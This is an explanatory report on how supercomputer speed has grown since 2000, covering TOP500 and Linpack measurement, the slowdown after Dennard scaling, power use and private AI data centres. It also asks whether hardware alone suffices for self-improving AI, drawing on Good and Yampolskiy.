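# Supercomputer growth since 2000 and whether hardware alone is enough for self-improving AI

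## What "enough hardware" means and how computing speed is measured

Supercomputers are machines in which thousands of processors work together on a single calculation. The fastest of November 2026 is about 445,000 times as fast as the fastest of November 2000. Some writers have long argued that self-improving computers now lack only the right software. If they are right, only ideas are missing, and someone could have them at any time. Otherwise, chips and electric power are missing too, and supplying those takes factories, power stations and years of work. Whether they are right depends on how one measures hardware, so this section begins with the units.

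### Units of calculation

The basic unit of computing is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 2.5 × 1.2. A computer's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. A teraflop/s is 10^12 operations per second, a petaflop/s is 10^15 and an exaflop/s is 10^18. Compute is the total amount of calculation available or used, counted in FLOP, so a one-petaflop/s machine running for a day supplies 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP of compute.

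Speed also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number holds about three. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so the same chip can process more of them per second. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) puts the theoretical maximum speed of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China, at 2.7 exaflop/s with 64-bit numbers, 5.4 with 32-bit numbers and 11 with 16-bit numbers. Much scientific simulation needs 64 bits, while AI mostly needs 16 or fewer, so the speeds quoted for scientific and AI machines are often not comparable.

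AI systems use compute for training and inference. The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, and training is the computation that produces them. A program has the model predict the next word of a text, compares the prediction with the real word, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

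### What Linpack measures

The figure of 445,000 comes from the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners have submitted a benchmark result. The list has come out twice a year since 1993. LineShine took first place in June 2026 and kept it in November (TOP500, 2026).

The benchmark is Linpack, in a version called HPL that suits large machines. The computer solves a dense system of linear equations, with n equations in n unknowns and, in general, every unknown in every equation. Much as a pupil would solve x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, it subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to eliminate an unknown, repeats this until one unknown remains, and then works backwards to find the rest. At each stage it works from the equation with the largest coefficient for the unknown being eliminated, which keeps rounding errors small.

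The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* require that solving a system of n linear equations take about ⅔n^3 operations in 64-bit arithmetic, where n is also the number of unknowns, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Dongarra gives n as 37,647,359 for LineShine's run. That comes to about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which takes about four and a half hours at the speed the machine achieved. The coefficients alone fill about 11 petabytes, most of the machine's memory.

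Theoretical peak is calculated without running the machine. For a single chip, it is the number of operations the chip can complete in each clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. In the example from TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an Intel Itanium 2 chip with four operations per cycle and 1.5 billion cycles per second has a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s. Adding up the peaks of all LineShine's processors gives 2.736 exaflop/s. Its measured Linpack speed, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), is 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80% of that peak. The remaining fifth is lost mostly because processors have to wait for data from memory or from each other.

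Eighty per cent is a high score, but Linpack makes computers look good because its work is very regular. The same machine runs at very different speeds on other tests.

| Measure | What it involves | LineShine's result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak | 64-bit arithmetic, worked out on paper | 2.736 exaflop/s |
| Linpack (HPL) | 64-bit arithmetic on dense equations | 2.198 exaflop/s |
| HPL-MxP | A similar problem, largely in lower precision | 7.92 exaflop/s |
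| HPCG | A problem that involves much movement of data | 0.022 exaflop/s |

On HPCG, which was designed to resemble everyday scientific programs, LineShine reaches 1% of its Linpack speed. On HPL-MxP, which is closer to the arithmetic of AI, the American system El Capitan scores 16.7 exaflop/s, twice LineShine's result, although it ranks second to LineShine on the main list.

The list's editors never meant Linpack to stand in for real applications, according to their paper *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015). They chose it because in the early 1990s it had by far the most documented results, while the main alternative could rank at most 40% of the systems of interest. They wanted one reproducible number that they could follow for decades.

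To keep that number comparable, they had to keep the algorithm the same. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a calculation, such as long division. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A well-known example is multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, which makes up most of the work in HPL. The ordinary method splits the product of two large grids into eight products of grids half as wide, while Strassen's algorithm needs only seven. Repeating this ten times, on smaller and smaller grids, leaves about a quarter of the original multiplications (⅞ to the tenth power) without any new hardware, though it requires extra additions and produces larger rounding errors.

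TOP500 bars Strassen's algorithm from its ranking. Strohmaier and colleagues explain that the benchmark calculates the number of operations from the problem size n instead of counting them as they happen, so a machine that used this shortcut would get credit for arithmetic it never did. The list is therefore designed to measure hardware, not improvements in algorithms, though skilled tuning also raises the score. ASCI White, the American machine that led the list in November 2000, measured 4,938 billion FLOP/s that year and 7,226 billion the next, with the same number of processors in TOP500's historical table. The 2000 result was only 44% of the machine's theoretical peak. Comparing theoretical peaks instead of measured speeds reduces the growth since then from 445,000-fold to about 246,000-fold.

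### What counts as self-improvement

The classic argument comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

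Good's argument starts from a machine that already outdoes everyone and leaves out how to build one. Good thought hardware was part of the difficulty. He guessed that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and he expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", with vast numbers of elements active at once. But he was not certain that so much hardware was necessary. Neurons are unreliable and the brain must carry a good deal of redundancy to compensate, so a computer with reliable parts might need far fewer operations per second.

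Better machines would also not necessarily lead to an explosion, because each improvement might be harder to make than the last. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarizes how the philosopher David Chalmers addresses this possibility, with the premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. Whether that premise holds is an empirical question.

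Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, sorts software into three levels. Self-modifying software changes the form of its code without improving it, as when a computer virus disguises itself to avoid detection. Self-improving software gets better at its task, but it usually keeps the same basic method and its gains soon shrink. Recursively self-improving software must also get better at improving itself, and it may replace its whole method more than once. Yampolskiy knew of no working software at this third level when he wrote.

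People apply the phrase "self-improving" to very different things, including programs that only tune their own parameters. One example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, which played millions of games against itself and within days surpassed the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* cites it to make Good's idea plausible, but it is a weak illustration because the games changed only the numbers inside the network. The learning procedure stayed as DeepMind's engineers had written it, so the system got better at Go but no better at designing Go programs.

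A program can also rewrite its own code and still stop improving. Yampolskiy's example is an optimising compiler, a program that takes code written by a person and makes it run faster. If someone applies it to its own code, the first pass might yield a compiler that is 20% more efficient and the second pass 3%, with no further gains after a few more passes. These percentages are illustrative, not measured. Access to its own code is not enough for the compiler to keep improving, because it can find only the kinds of improvement that its method already covers.

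A research system that designs its successor comes closest to what Good had in mind. It would propose a new training method, run experiments, judge the results and hand the work over to a more capable successor. Partial versions exist. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", but he said this was not yet self-improving AI. Scientific American explained that people still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress. Yampolskiy calls improvement by such mixed teams indirect recursive improvement, and he reserves the direct kind for a system that makes all the modifications itself.

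Self-improving AI means an AI system that changes itself or its successors in ways that make them better at making further such changes. Good and Yampolskiy differ on whether adding hardware counts. Good allowed that a machine might improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". For Yampolskiy, buying extra memory does not qualify, because it makes the system faster but no better at improving itself; the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory. By his account, a system that grows only because its owners keep buying chips is not self-improving either.

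### Three senses of "enough"

Hardware may be enough to run a capable system, even if nobody has written that system yet. This is a question about inference, and the relevant measure is the number of FLOP/s the system needs to work at a useful speed. Dongarra reports a simulation on LineShine with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the numbers in a human brain, so in one respect the machine Good priced now exists. However, the simulation is a tool for studying brain dynamics, and Dongarra does not present it as a mind. A machine can have the capacity to simulate that many neurons and synapses without anyone knowing how to connect them to make a mind.

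Second, "enough hardware" may mean enough to discover and train such a system. This includes the compute for the final training run and for all the researchers' failed attempts. Yampolskiy points out that a human infant has suitable hardware from birth but still needs decades of education to perform like an adult. Finding the design takes compute beyond that needed for training. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect human-level machines before hardware was as powerful as a brain, and he expected the software to take many false starts and much experimentation even then.

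In its most demanding sense, "enough hardware" means enough to keep a system improving itself. This depends on how much compute each further round of improvement takes, and whether that amount rises faster than the system learns to use compute more efficiently. Yampolskiy observes that people already have access to their own source code, their DNA, yet do not understand how it produces their intelligence, let alone how to improve it.

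An example with invented round numbers shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a program as good as a human AI researcher needs one petaflop/s to run. LineShine, at its 16-bit peak, could then run about 11,000 copies at once, so the answer to the first question is yes. Suppose also that training the program takes 10^26 FLOP. A one-petaflop/s machine, which is enough to run one copy, would need some 3,200 years to train it. LineShine would need about 105 days if the first attempt succeeds. If the researchers need a hundred full-size attempts, it would need 29 years. Once the program exists, it can start work on its successor. But if only a full-size training run can show whether an idea works, each test takes another 105 days of the whole machine, however fast the 11,000 copies run. If small experiments give a reliable answer, the wait might fall to hours.

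Some people argue that today's computers are already powerful enough for self-improving AI and that only the software is missing, a situation called hardware overhang. Others argue that computing power sets the pace of AI, so the supply of compute will limit both when self-improvement begins and how fast it continues.

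## How fast the listed supercomputers have grown since 2000

ASCI White stood in a classified area of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It weighed 106 tons and covered the area of two basketball courts, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001*. A Linpack calculation that would have taken ASCI White a year at its November 2000 speed would take LineShine about 71 seconds.

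Sixteen machines have led the list since November 2000: nine in the United States, four in China and three in Japan. Owners often enlarge or retune a machine after it first appears on the list, so a date in brackets marks a score from a later list.

| First list at No. 1 | System | Country | Linpack speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | ASCI White | United States | 4.938 teraflop/s |
| June 2002 | Earth Simulator | Japan | 35.86 teraflop/s |
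| November 2004 | BlueGene/L | United States | 70.72 teraflop/s; 478.2 (November 2007) |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | United States | 1.105 petaflop/s (November 2008) |
| November 2009 | Jaguar | United States | 1.759 petaflop/s |
| November 2010 | Tianhe-1A | China | 2.566 petaflop/s |
| June 2011 | K computer | Japan | 10.51 petaflop/s (November 2011) |
| June 2012 | Sequoia | United States | 17.17 petaflop/s (November 2013) |
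| November 2012 | Titan | United States | 17.59 petaflop/s |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | China | 33.86 petaflop/s |
| June 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight | China | 93.0 petaflop/s |
| June 2018 | Summit | United States | 122.3 petaflop/s; 143.5 (November 2018) |
| June 2020 | Fugaku | Japan | 442.0 petaflop/s (November 2021) |
| June 2022 | Frontier | United States | 1.353 exaflop/s (June 2026) |
| November 2024 | El Capitan | United States | 1.742 exaflop/s; 1.809 (November 2025) |
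| June 2026 | LineShine | China | 2.198 exaflop/s |

The record speed rises in jumps. The Earth Simulator, built to model the global climate, was almost five times as fast as ASCI White was by then. TOP500 calls this leap unparalleled in the history of the list in *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*. In *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers*, Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai (2020) studied the lists from 1993 to 2018 and found that a new leader had on average twice the score of the machine it displaced. The latest jumps were smaller, with El Capitan entering the list 29% ahead of Frontier and LineShine entering 22% ahead of El Capitan.

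### Growth rates

The sum of all 500 Linpack results is a steadier guide to growth than the top of the list, where a single machine can cause a jump. This total was 88.1 teraflop/s in November 2000 (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, *17th Edition of TOP500 List of World's Fastest Supercomputers Released*, 2001), 250 petaflop/s in November 2013 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2013), 18.74 exaflop/s in June 2026 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026) and 19.57 exaflop/s in November 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026).

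From November 2000 to November 2013, the aggregate grew 250,000 ÷ 88.1 ≈ 2,840-fold. The thirteenth root of 2,840 is 1.84, so the aggregate grew by a factor of 1.84 in an average year and doubled every ln 2 ÷ ln 1.84 ≈ 1.14 years, or just under 14 months. In the next 13 years, it grew 19,570 ÷ 250 ≈ 78-fold, which is a factor of 1.40 per year and a doubling about every 25 months.

The same calculation works for the fastest machine and for the slowest one on the list.

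| | November 2000 | November 2013 | November 2026 | Yearly growth, 2000–2013 | Yearly growth, 2013–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 4.938 teraflop/s | 33.86 petaflop/s | 2.198 exaflop/s | 1.97× (doubling in 12 months) | 1.38× (26 months) |
| All 500 | 88.1 teraflop/s | 250 petaflop/s | 19.57 exaflop/s | 1.84× (14 months) | 1.40× (25 months) |
| No. 500 | 55.1 gigaflop/s | 117.8 teraflop/s | 2.857 petaflop/s | 1.80× (14 months) | 1.28× (34 months) |

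The No. 1 system's speed grew by an average factor of 1.65 a year over the full 26 years, but growth was faster in the first half of the period than in the second. A thousandfold increase takes about ten years at the earlier rate and more than 21 years at the later one. If the combined performance of the listed systems had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have reached 709 exaflop/s in November 2026, 36 times the actual figure.

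Dividing the record at November 2012, when Titan led, instead of November 2013 changes little. The No. 1 system's performance grew by a factor of 1.98 a year before the earlier date and 1.41 a year after it. Using the earlier date checks whether the result depends on Tianhe-2, which raised the base for later growth when it appeared in June 2013, two years ahead of its expected deployment (TOP500, 2013).

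Growth has slowed the most at the bottom of the list. ASCI White was 90 times as fast as the slowest system on its list, Tianhe-2 was 287 times as fast, and LineShine is 770 times as fast. The five exascale machines now supply 38% of the list's combined performance. A typical owner of a listed computer has therefore gained much less speed since 2013 than the top system's growth suggests.

### Why growth slowed

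The slowdown began in the lower ranks in 2008. In a 2015 paper on the list, Strohmaier and colleagues found that performance had grown by a factor of 1.91 a year until then, and that the last-ranked system's performance grew by a factor of only 1.55 a year afterwards. They put Moore's law, the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, at 1.59 a year.

They then divided the growth into two factors, the Linpack speed of each processor chip and the number of chips in a machine. Speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.45 a year both before and after 2008. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.29 a year before 2008 and only 1.07 a year after it. Multiplying the two gives 1.87 for the earlier period, which is close to the growth they observed, and 1.55 for the later one, which matches it. In their sample, which leaves out machines with special-purpose chips, growth slowed because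 buyers were increasing the number of chips per machine more slowly.

In a 2019 talk, Strohmaier gave a deeper cause, the end of Dennard scaling (The Next Platform, 2019). Dennard scaling is the rule that smaller transistors can run faster without raising the power a chip uses per unit of area. The power a transistor needs for switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt) times the square of the voltage times the clock frequency. If a manufacturer shrinks every dimension and the voltage to 70% of their old values, capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, the square of the voltage falls to 0.49, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then needs 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4 ≈ 0.48 of its former power. It also takes up 0.49 of its former area, so about twice as many fit on the chip, and the chip uses about as much power as before.

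The rule stopped holding between 2005 and 2007. Transistors had become so small that current leaked through them, and manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the size. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor roughly unchanged (0.7 × 1 × 1.4 ≈ 1), so a chip with twice as many transistors would use twice the power and overheat. Manufacturers therefore held clock speeds roughly level and used the extra transistors to add cores, the separate processing units of a chip.

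ASCI White's processors ran at 375 million cycles per second and LineShine's run at 1.55 billion, an increase of only 4.1 times in a quarter of a century. Over the same period, the number of cores rose from 8,192 to 13.8 million, a factor of 1,683, and the number of operations each core can complete in a cycle rose from 4 to 128, a factor of 32. Multiplied together, these three increases give the growth in theoretical peak since ASCI White's June 2001 configuration, a factor of about 223,000. Nearly all of that growth came from doing more operations at once, so a calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one has gained very little from it.

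Strohmaier's explanation is consistent with the finding that speed per chip never slowed, because extra cores made up for the stalled clock on Linpack. Most other software gains less from extra cores. The Next Platform points out that doubling the clock reliably doubles a program's speed, while doubling the cores usually achieves less. Commercial buyers, who fill the lower ranks of the list, watch the price of performance closely. Strohmaier argued that when new machines disappointed them, they put off the purchase or bought a smaller system. If so, the end of Dennard scaling affected the list through purchasing decisions, which would explain why it appears in the data as a shortage of added chips. The recession that began in 2007 does not seem to explain the low growth, which continued long after the economy recovered.

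The list's total performance kept growing at its old pace for another five years and slowed only in June 2013. Large government laboratories dominate this total. Their yearly budgets are fairly stable, so when a new machine offered too small an improvement, they saved for an extra year or two and bought a proportionally larger one. Between 2008 and 2013, the average age of a listed system rose from 7.6 months to more than 15. Laboratories could not keep lengthening the time between purchases, partly because users also needed newer memory and storage. Graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many simple operations in parallel, may also have helped sustain growth for a time, but a laboratory can benefit from switching to them only once. Total performance grew by 54% in the year to November 2013 and by 24% in the following year, to 309 petaflop/s, when TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) recorded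 the lowest turnover of systems in two decades.

Forecasters noticed the slowdown but underestimated it. Vice reported in June 2014 that TOP500's projected curves pointed to an exaflop/s machine by around 2020. The first one on the list, Frontier, took the No. 1 spot in 2022. Strohmaier and colleagues calculated that performance rose about 1,000-fold in 11 years before 2008 and expected only about 100-fold growth in the years ahead. In the 11 years from November 2014 to November 2025, aggregate performance grew 49-fold and the No. 1 system's performance grew 53-fold.

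A later estimate has been more accurate. In *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*, Strohmaier (2018) estimated that a 1,000-fold increase would take 20 years, or growth by a factor of 1.41 a year. From June 2018 to November 2026, the list's aggregate performance rose from 1.21 to 19.57 exaflop/s, or by a factor of 1.39 a year. Strohmaier also expected growth to slow further once Moore's law runs out. The aggregate shows no clear sign of this so far, although it grew by only 4.4% in the last six months of the record.

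### Electric power

Larger machines also need more electricity. The Earth Simulator drew 3.2 megawatts (TOP500, 2004), while LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts. Running LineShine at that level for a year takes about 370 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $37 million at an assumed price of ten US cents per kilowatt-hour.

| System | Linpack speed | Power | Gigaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator (2002) | 35.86 teraflop/s | 3.2 MW | 0.011 |
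| Tianhe-2 (2013) | 33.86 petaflop/s | 17.8 MW | 1.9 |
| Summit (2018) | 122.3 petaflop/s | 8.8 MW | 13.9 |
| El Capitan (2025) | 1.809 exaflop/s | 29.7 MW | 60.9 |
| LineShine (2026) | 2.198 exaflop/s | 42.2 MW | 52.1 |

LineShine is about 61,000 times as fast as the Earth Simulator and uses 13 times the power, so it does about 4,600 times as much calculation per watt. At the Earth Simulator's efficiency, LineShine would need almost 200 gigawatts.

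Efficiency is now improving more slowly. It rose by a factor of 1.60 a year between the Earth Simulator and Tianhe-2, and by 1.29 a year between Tianhe-2 and LineShine. Growth in power also slowed, from a factor of 1.17 a year to 1.07. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for about 70% of the slowdown between these machines and power for the rest. That share is imprecise because it is based on only three machines of very different design, but the Green500, which ranks the listed systems by gigaflop/s per watt, supports the general picture. Its best system delivered 18.4 gigaflop/s per watt in June 2018. The 2026 leader, KAIROS, delivers 73.3, a fourfold improvement in eight years, or a factor of 1.19 a year. KAIROS is a small machine in Toulouse, ranked No. 446 on the main list in June, and small systems have an advantage in the Green500 because efficiency tends to fall slightly as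 machines of the same type get larger.

If the No. 1 system's performance kept growing by a factor of 1.38 a year while efficiency grew by only 1.19, its power draw would rise by about 16% a year, taking LineShine's 42 megawatts to roughly 190 in ten years. Feldman (2017) wrote in *TOP500 Meanderings* that a computing centre that reaches the limit of its power supply can build a larger facility, wait for more efficient hardware, or send some of its work to a commercial cloud. Each of these slows the growth of the list. Feldman also predicted that there would be only a handful of exascale machines worldwide, which were then planned at 20 to 30 megawatts. Nine years later the list has five, and two of them, Aurora and LineShine, draw more power than planned.

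### What Linpack leaves out

A real scientific program can come reasonably close to a machine's Linpack speed. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the No. 1 systems from 1993 to 2014 with the winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly award for outstanding scientific applications on supercomputers. On average, the winning programs ran at half the Linpack speed of the fastest machine of their year. Their speed grew almost as quickly, by a factor of 1.85 a year compared with 1.89 for the No. 1 systems. Expert teams tuned these programs, so the results tell us little about ordinary software, but they show that Linpack growth over those two decades was not an artefact of the benchmark.

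LineShine reaches only 1% of its Linpack speed on HPCG, the conjugate-gradient benchmark. HPCG solves a sparse system of equations, in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. Such a system arises, for example, when each point in a model of the atmosphere depends only on its neighbours. HPCG fetches each coefficient from memory and uses it for just one multiplication and one addition, whereas Linpack uses each number it fetches many times.

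Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Sim and colleagues compared the bytes per second that leading machines could fetch with the operations per second they could perform. The highest ratio fell from 1.2 bytes per operation in 2009, on BlueGene/L, to 0.13 on Summit. At that ratio, Summit can perform about 62 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 64-bit (eight-byte) number. A program that performs only two operations on each number it fetches can therefore reach at most about 3% of the machine's theoretical peak. Strohmaier's 2018 figures put Summit at 1.6% of its peak.

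The leading supercomputers have sped up less on HPCG than on Linpack. From Summit in June 2018 to LineShine in 2026, the leading machine's Linpack speed rose 18-fold and its HPCG speed rose 7.5-fold. Fugaku, which last led the main list in November 2021, has a fifth of LineShine's Linpack speed but still reaches 16 petaflop/s on HPCG, nearly three quarters of LineShine's 22.

Growth looks faster in low-precision arithmetic, which AI mostly uses. In the HPL-MxP test, a program first solves the equations roughly, using short numbers. It then uses 64-bit arithmetic to measure and correct the error, repeating this until the result is as accurate as an ordinary Linpack solution. El Capitan's leading score of 16.7 exaflop/s is about 3.4 million times ASCI White's Linpack speed in November 2000. The comparison is uneven because it sets lower-precision operations against full 64-bit ones.

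The ranking also changes, and a machine with a modest place on the TOP500 can be a powerful AI computer. LineShine has no GPUs or similar chips designed for short numbers, and it runs only 3.6 times as fast in mixed precision as on Linpack, so it ranks fourth behind El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 GPUs, runs 24.4 times as fast. It was only No. 21 on the June 2026 list, with 6% of LineShine's Linpack speed, but it reaches 42% of LineShine's mixed-precision speed.

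### Machines that are not on the list

Submission to the TOP500 is voluntary, and for years the operators of China's largest machines did not take part. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China was known to have several exascale-class systems that it no longer submitted. China had 41% of the listed systems in June 2018. In November 2026 it had 18 of the 500, while the United States had 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois also refuses to submit results, according to The Next Platform (2025).

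The table of leaders may therefore be wrong for some years before 2026, since an unlisted Chinese machine could have been the fastest in the world. Unlisted scientific machines are less likely to explain the slowdown. Even if those of 2026 were together as fast as all 500 listed machines, the aggregate would have grown by a factor of 1.48 a year since 2013 instead of 1.40, still far below the earlier 1.84. Private AI data centres are a much larger omission, and ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes the record low of 27 new systems on the November 2026 list to their demand for components.

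## Computing power outside the list: private AI data centres

The November 2026 list had 27 new systems, the fewest ever "by a wide margin", according to TOP500 (2026). The June list had 44, according to Tarre's *AMD chips power 191 supercomputers as rankings shift* (2026). In remarks quoted by ITPro, the list's editors explained the fall by saying that five large American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that growth had "shifted toward AI factories", meaning data centres filled with AI chips.

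Demand from AI companies may not be the whole explanation. Turnover also reached a record low in November 2020, before the present boom, and TOP500 (2020) described a flattening growth curve at that time. The editors say the next change at the top depends on when the next generation of large systems is ready. If timing is the main cause, the number of new systems should recover within a few lists.

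The TOP500 list contains little of the hardware that AI companies use. Of the ten leading machines named in Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), only Microsoft's Eagle, at No. 7, belongs to one of the five companies. To learn about the rest of the companies' hardware, researchers have to find the data centres themselves.

### Growth from 2019 to 2025

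Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched the web for company announcements and combined the results with TOP500 entries that had many GPUs and a database of notable AI models. To qualify, a system had to be on a single campus, contain chips suited to training large AI models, and start operating with at least 1% of the speed of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. They found 501 such systems from 2019 to early 2025.

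To measure growth, they kept the 389 systems they could confirm with high certainty and fitted a trend to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when first switched on. They measured speed as theoretical peak performance with 16-bit numbers.

The speed of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling about every nine months. The number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which together account for the overall growth. On the TOP500, the number of chips per machine almost stopped growing after 2008, but AI companies were willing to pay for many more chips and the electricity to run them. The power needs of their leading systems doubled each year and the hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9, while calculation per watt grew by a factor of only 1.34.

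The speed of the leading AI system grew more slowly than the fitted trend. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. It had 200,000 chips and over 50 times the 16-bit speed of Summit, the leader at the start of 2019, which works out to growth by a factor of about 1.9 a year. The trend is steeper because it starts far below the speed of Summit and several other early machines. Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether those machines were the largest until 2021 or whether their data missed others. From Summit in November 2018 to El Capitan in November 2024, the top Linpack speed grew by a factor of 1.5 a year. AI hardware grew faster than that whether measured by the trend or by the leading systems, but the gap is much narrower for the leading systems.

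Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but it includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. The trend among the largest systems can be measured without recording every small one, but a few large systems that their owners never announced could change it.

### The largest sites and the world's stock of chips

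The research institute Epoch AI, where several of Pilz's co-authors worked, now tracks individual sites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts study satellite images, building permits and company disclosures to estimate how much power and compute each site has. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, has these three at the top:

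| Site | Main user | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 MW |

New Carlisle has about 25 times the power of LineShine. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The order of the first two is uncertain because an undated Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts and leaves the other two figures unchanged.

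According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the electrical power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI separately calculates that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Power has thus grown by a factor of 2.3 a year and computing capacity by a factor of 3.3, so the capacity per watt of the record sites has risen by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Growth has been faster than the 2019–2025 trend, but two years is a short period and the result depends on a few very large projects.

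Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the institute divides another chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

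In reports on the November list, Tom's Hardware wrote that the world's installed AI capacity exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents, while ITPro gave 15.8 million as the total for the biggest known data centres. Epoch AI's pages confirm that ITPro's figure is a total for known sites. The 15 million figure is an old worldwide estimate from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026.

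Epoch AI has consistently separated the total for the sites it tracks from the worldwide total. In *Largest AI Data Center*, it reported that tracked sites were operating 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, or 26% of the 20.2 million sold worldwide through 2025. By 16 September it had added many more sites and estimated that the 86 it then tracked held 44% of global AI compute. The 15.8 million is the total for 96 tracked sites in November.

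If those 96 sites also hold about 44%, the world total is roughly 36 million. Growth rates give a similar answer. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year in early 2026, and the total stock 3.3-fold, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. At those rates, the 20.2 million would have grown to between 36 and 43 million by mid-August, leaving three months to install the chips before the November count. Both calculations are rough. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for chip sales could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and some of the chips sold have not yet been installed in a data centre.

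### The two largest sites and El Capitan

ITPro reports that the two biggest tracked sites, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, together have 2,120,369 H100-equivalents. Pilz and colleagues give Colossus a 16-bit speed of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s for its 200,000 chips, a mix of H100s and the closely related H200s, which works out to 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. At that speed, the two sites have a combined 16-bit peak of about 2.12 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 2,120 exaflop/s. This is about 127 times El Capitan's mixed-precision score of 16.7 exaflop/s.

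The same conversion puts the other totals on one scale.

| Hardware | Date | H100-equivalents | 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | March 2025 | 0.2 million | 200 exaflop/s |
| Two largest sites | November 2026 | 2.12 million | 2,120 exaflop/s |
| 96 tracked sites | November 2026 | 15.8 million | 15,800 exaflop/s |
| AI chips sold worldwide | End of 2025 | 20.2 million | 20,200 exaflop/s |

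The ratio of 127 is an upper bound, because it divides a theoretical peak by a measured speed. Chips rarely reach their peak, and they have to exchange more data when more of them work on one problem. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has a stated 64-bit speed of 317 petaflop/s but reached 220.79, or 70% of that, on Linpack, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). If the two AI sites also reached 70% of their peak on El Capitan's test, the ratio would be 89, and at 40% it would be 51. The sites are also in different states, so they could not run that test as one machine without losing much of their speed.

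The AI sites' peak speed and El Capitan's mixed-precision score cannot be compared with a 64-bit Linpack result. AI chips use most of their circuitry for arithmetic on short numbers, so their speed falls steeply as the numbers get longer. Lux can perform 20 exaflop/s with 8-bit numbers, 63 times its stated 64-bit speed, even though the numbers are one-eighth as long. The two sites' 2,120 exaflop/s is almost 1,000 times LineShine's Linpack speed, but most of that difference comes from the change of precision rather than extra hardware.

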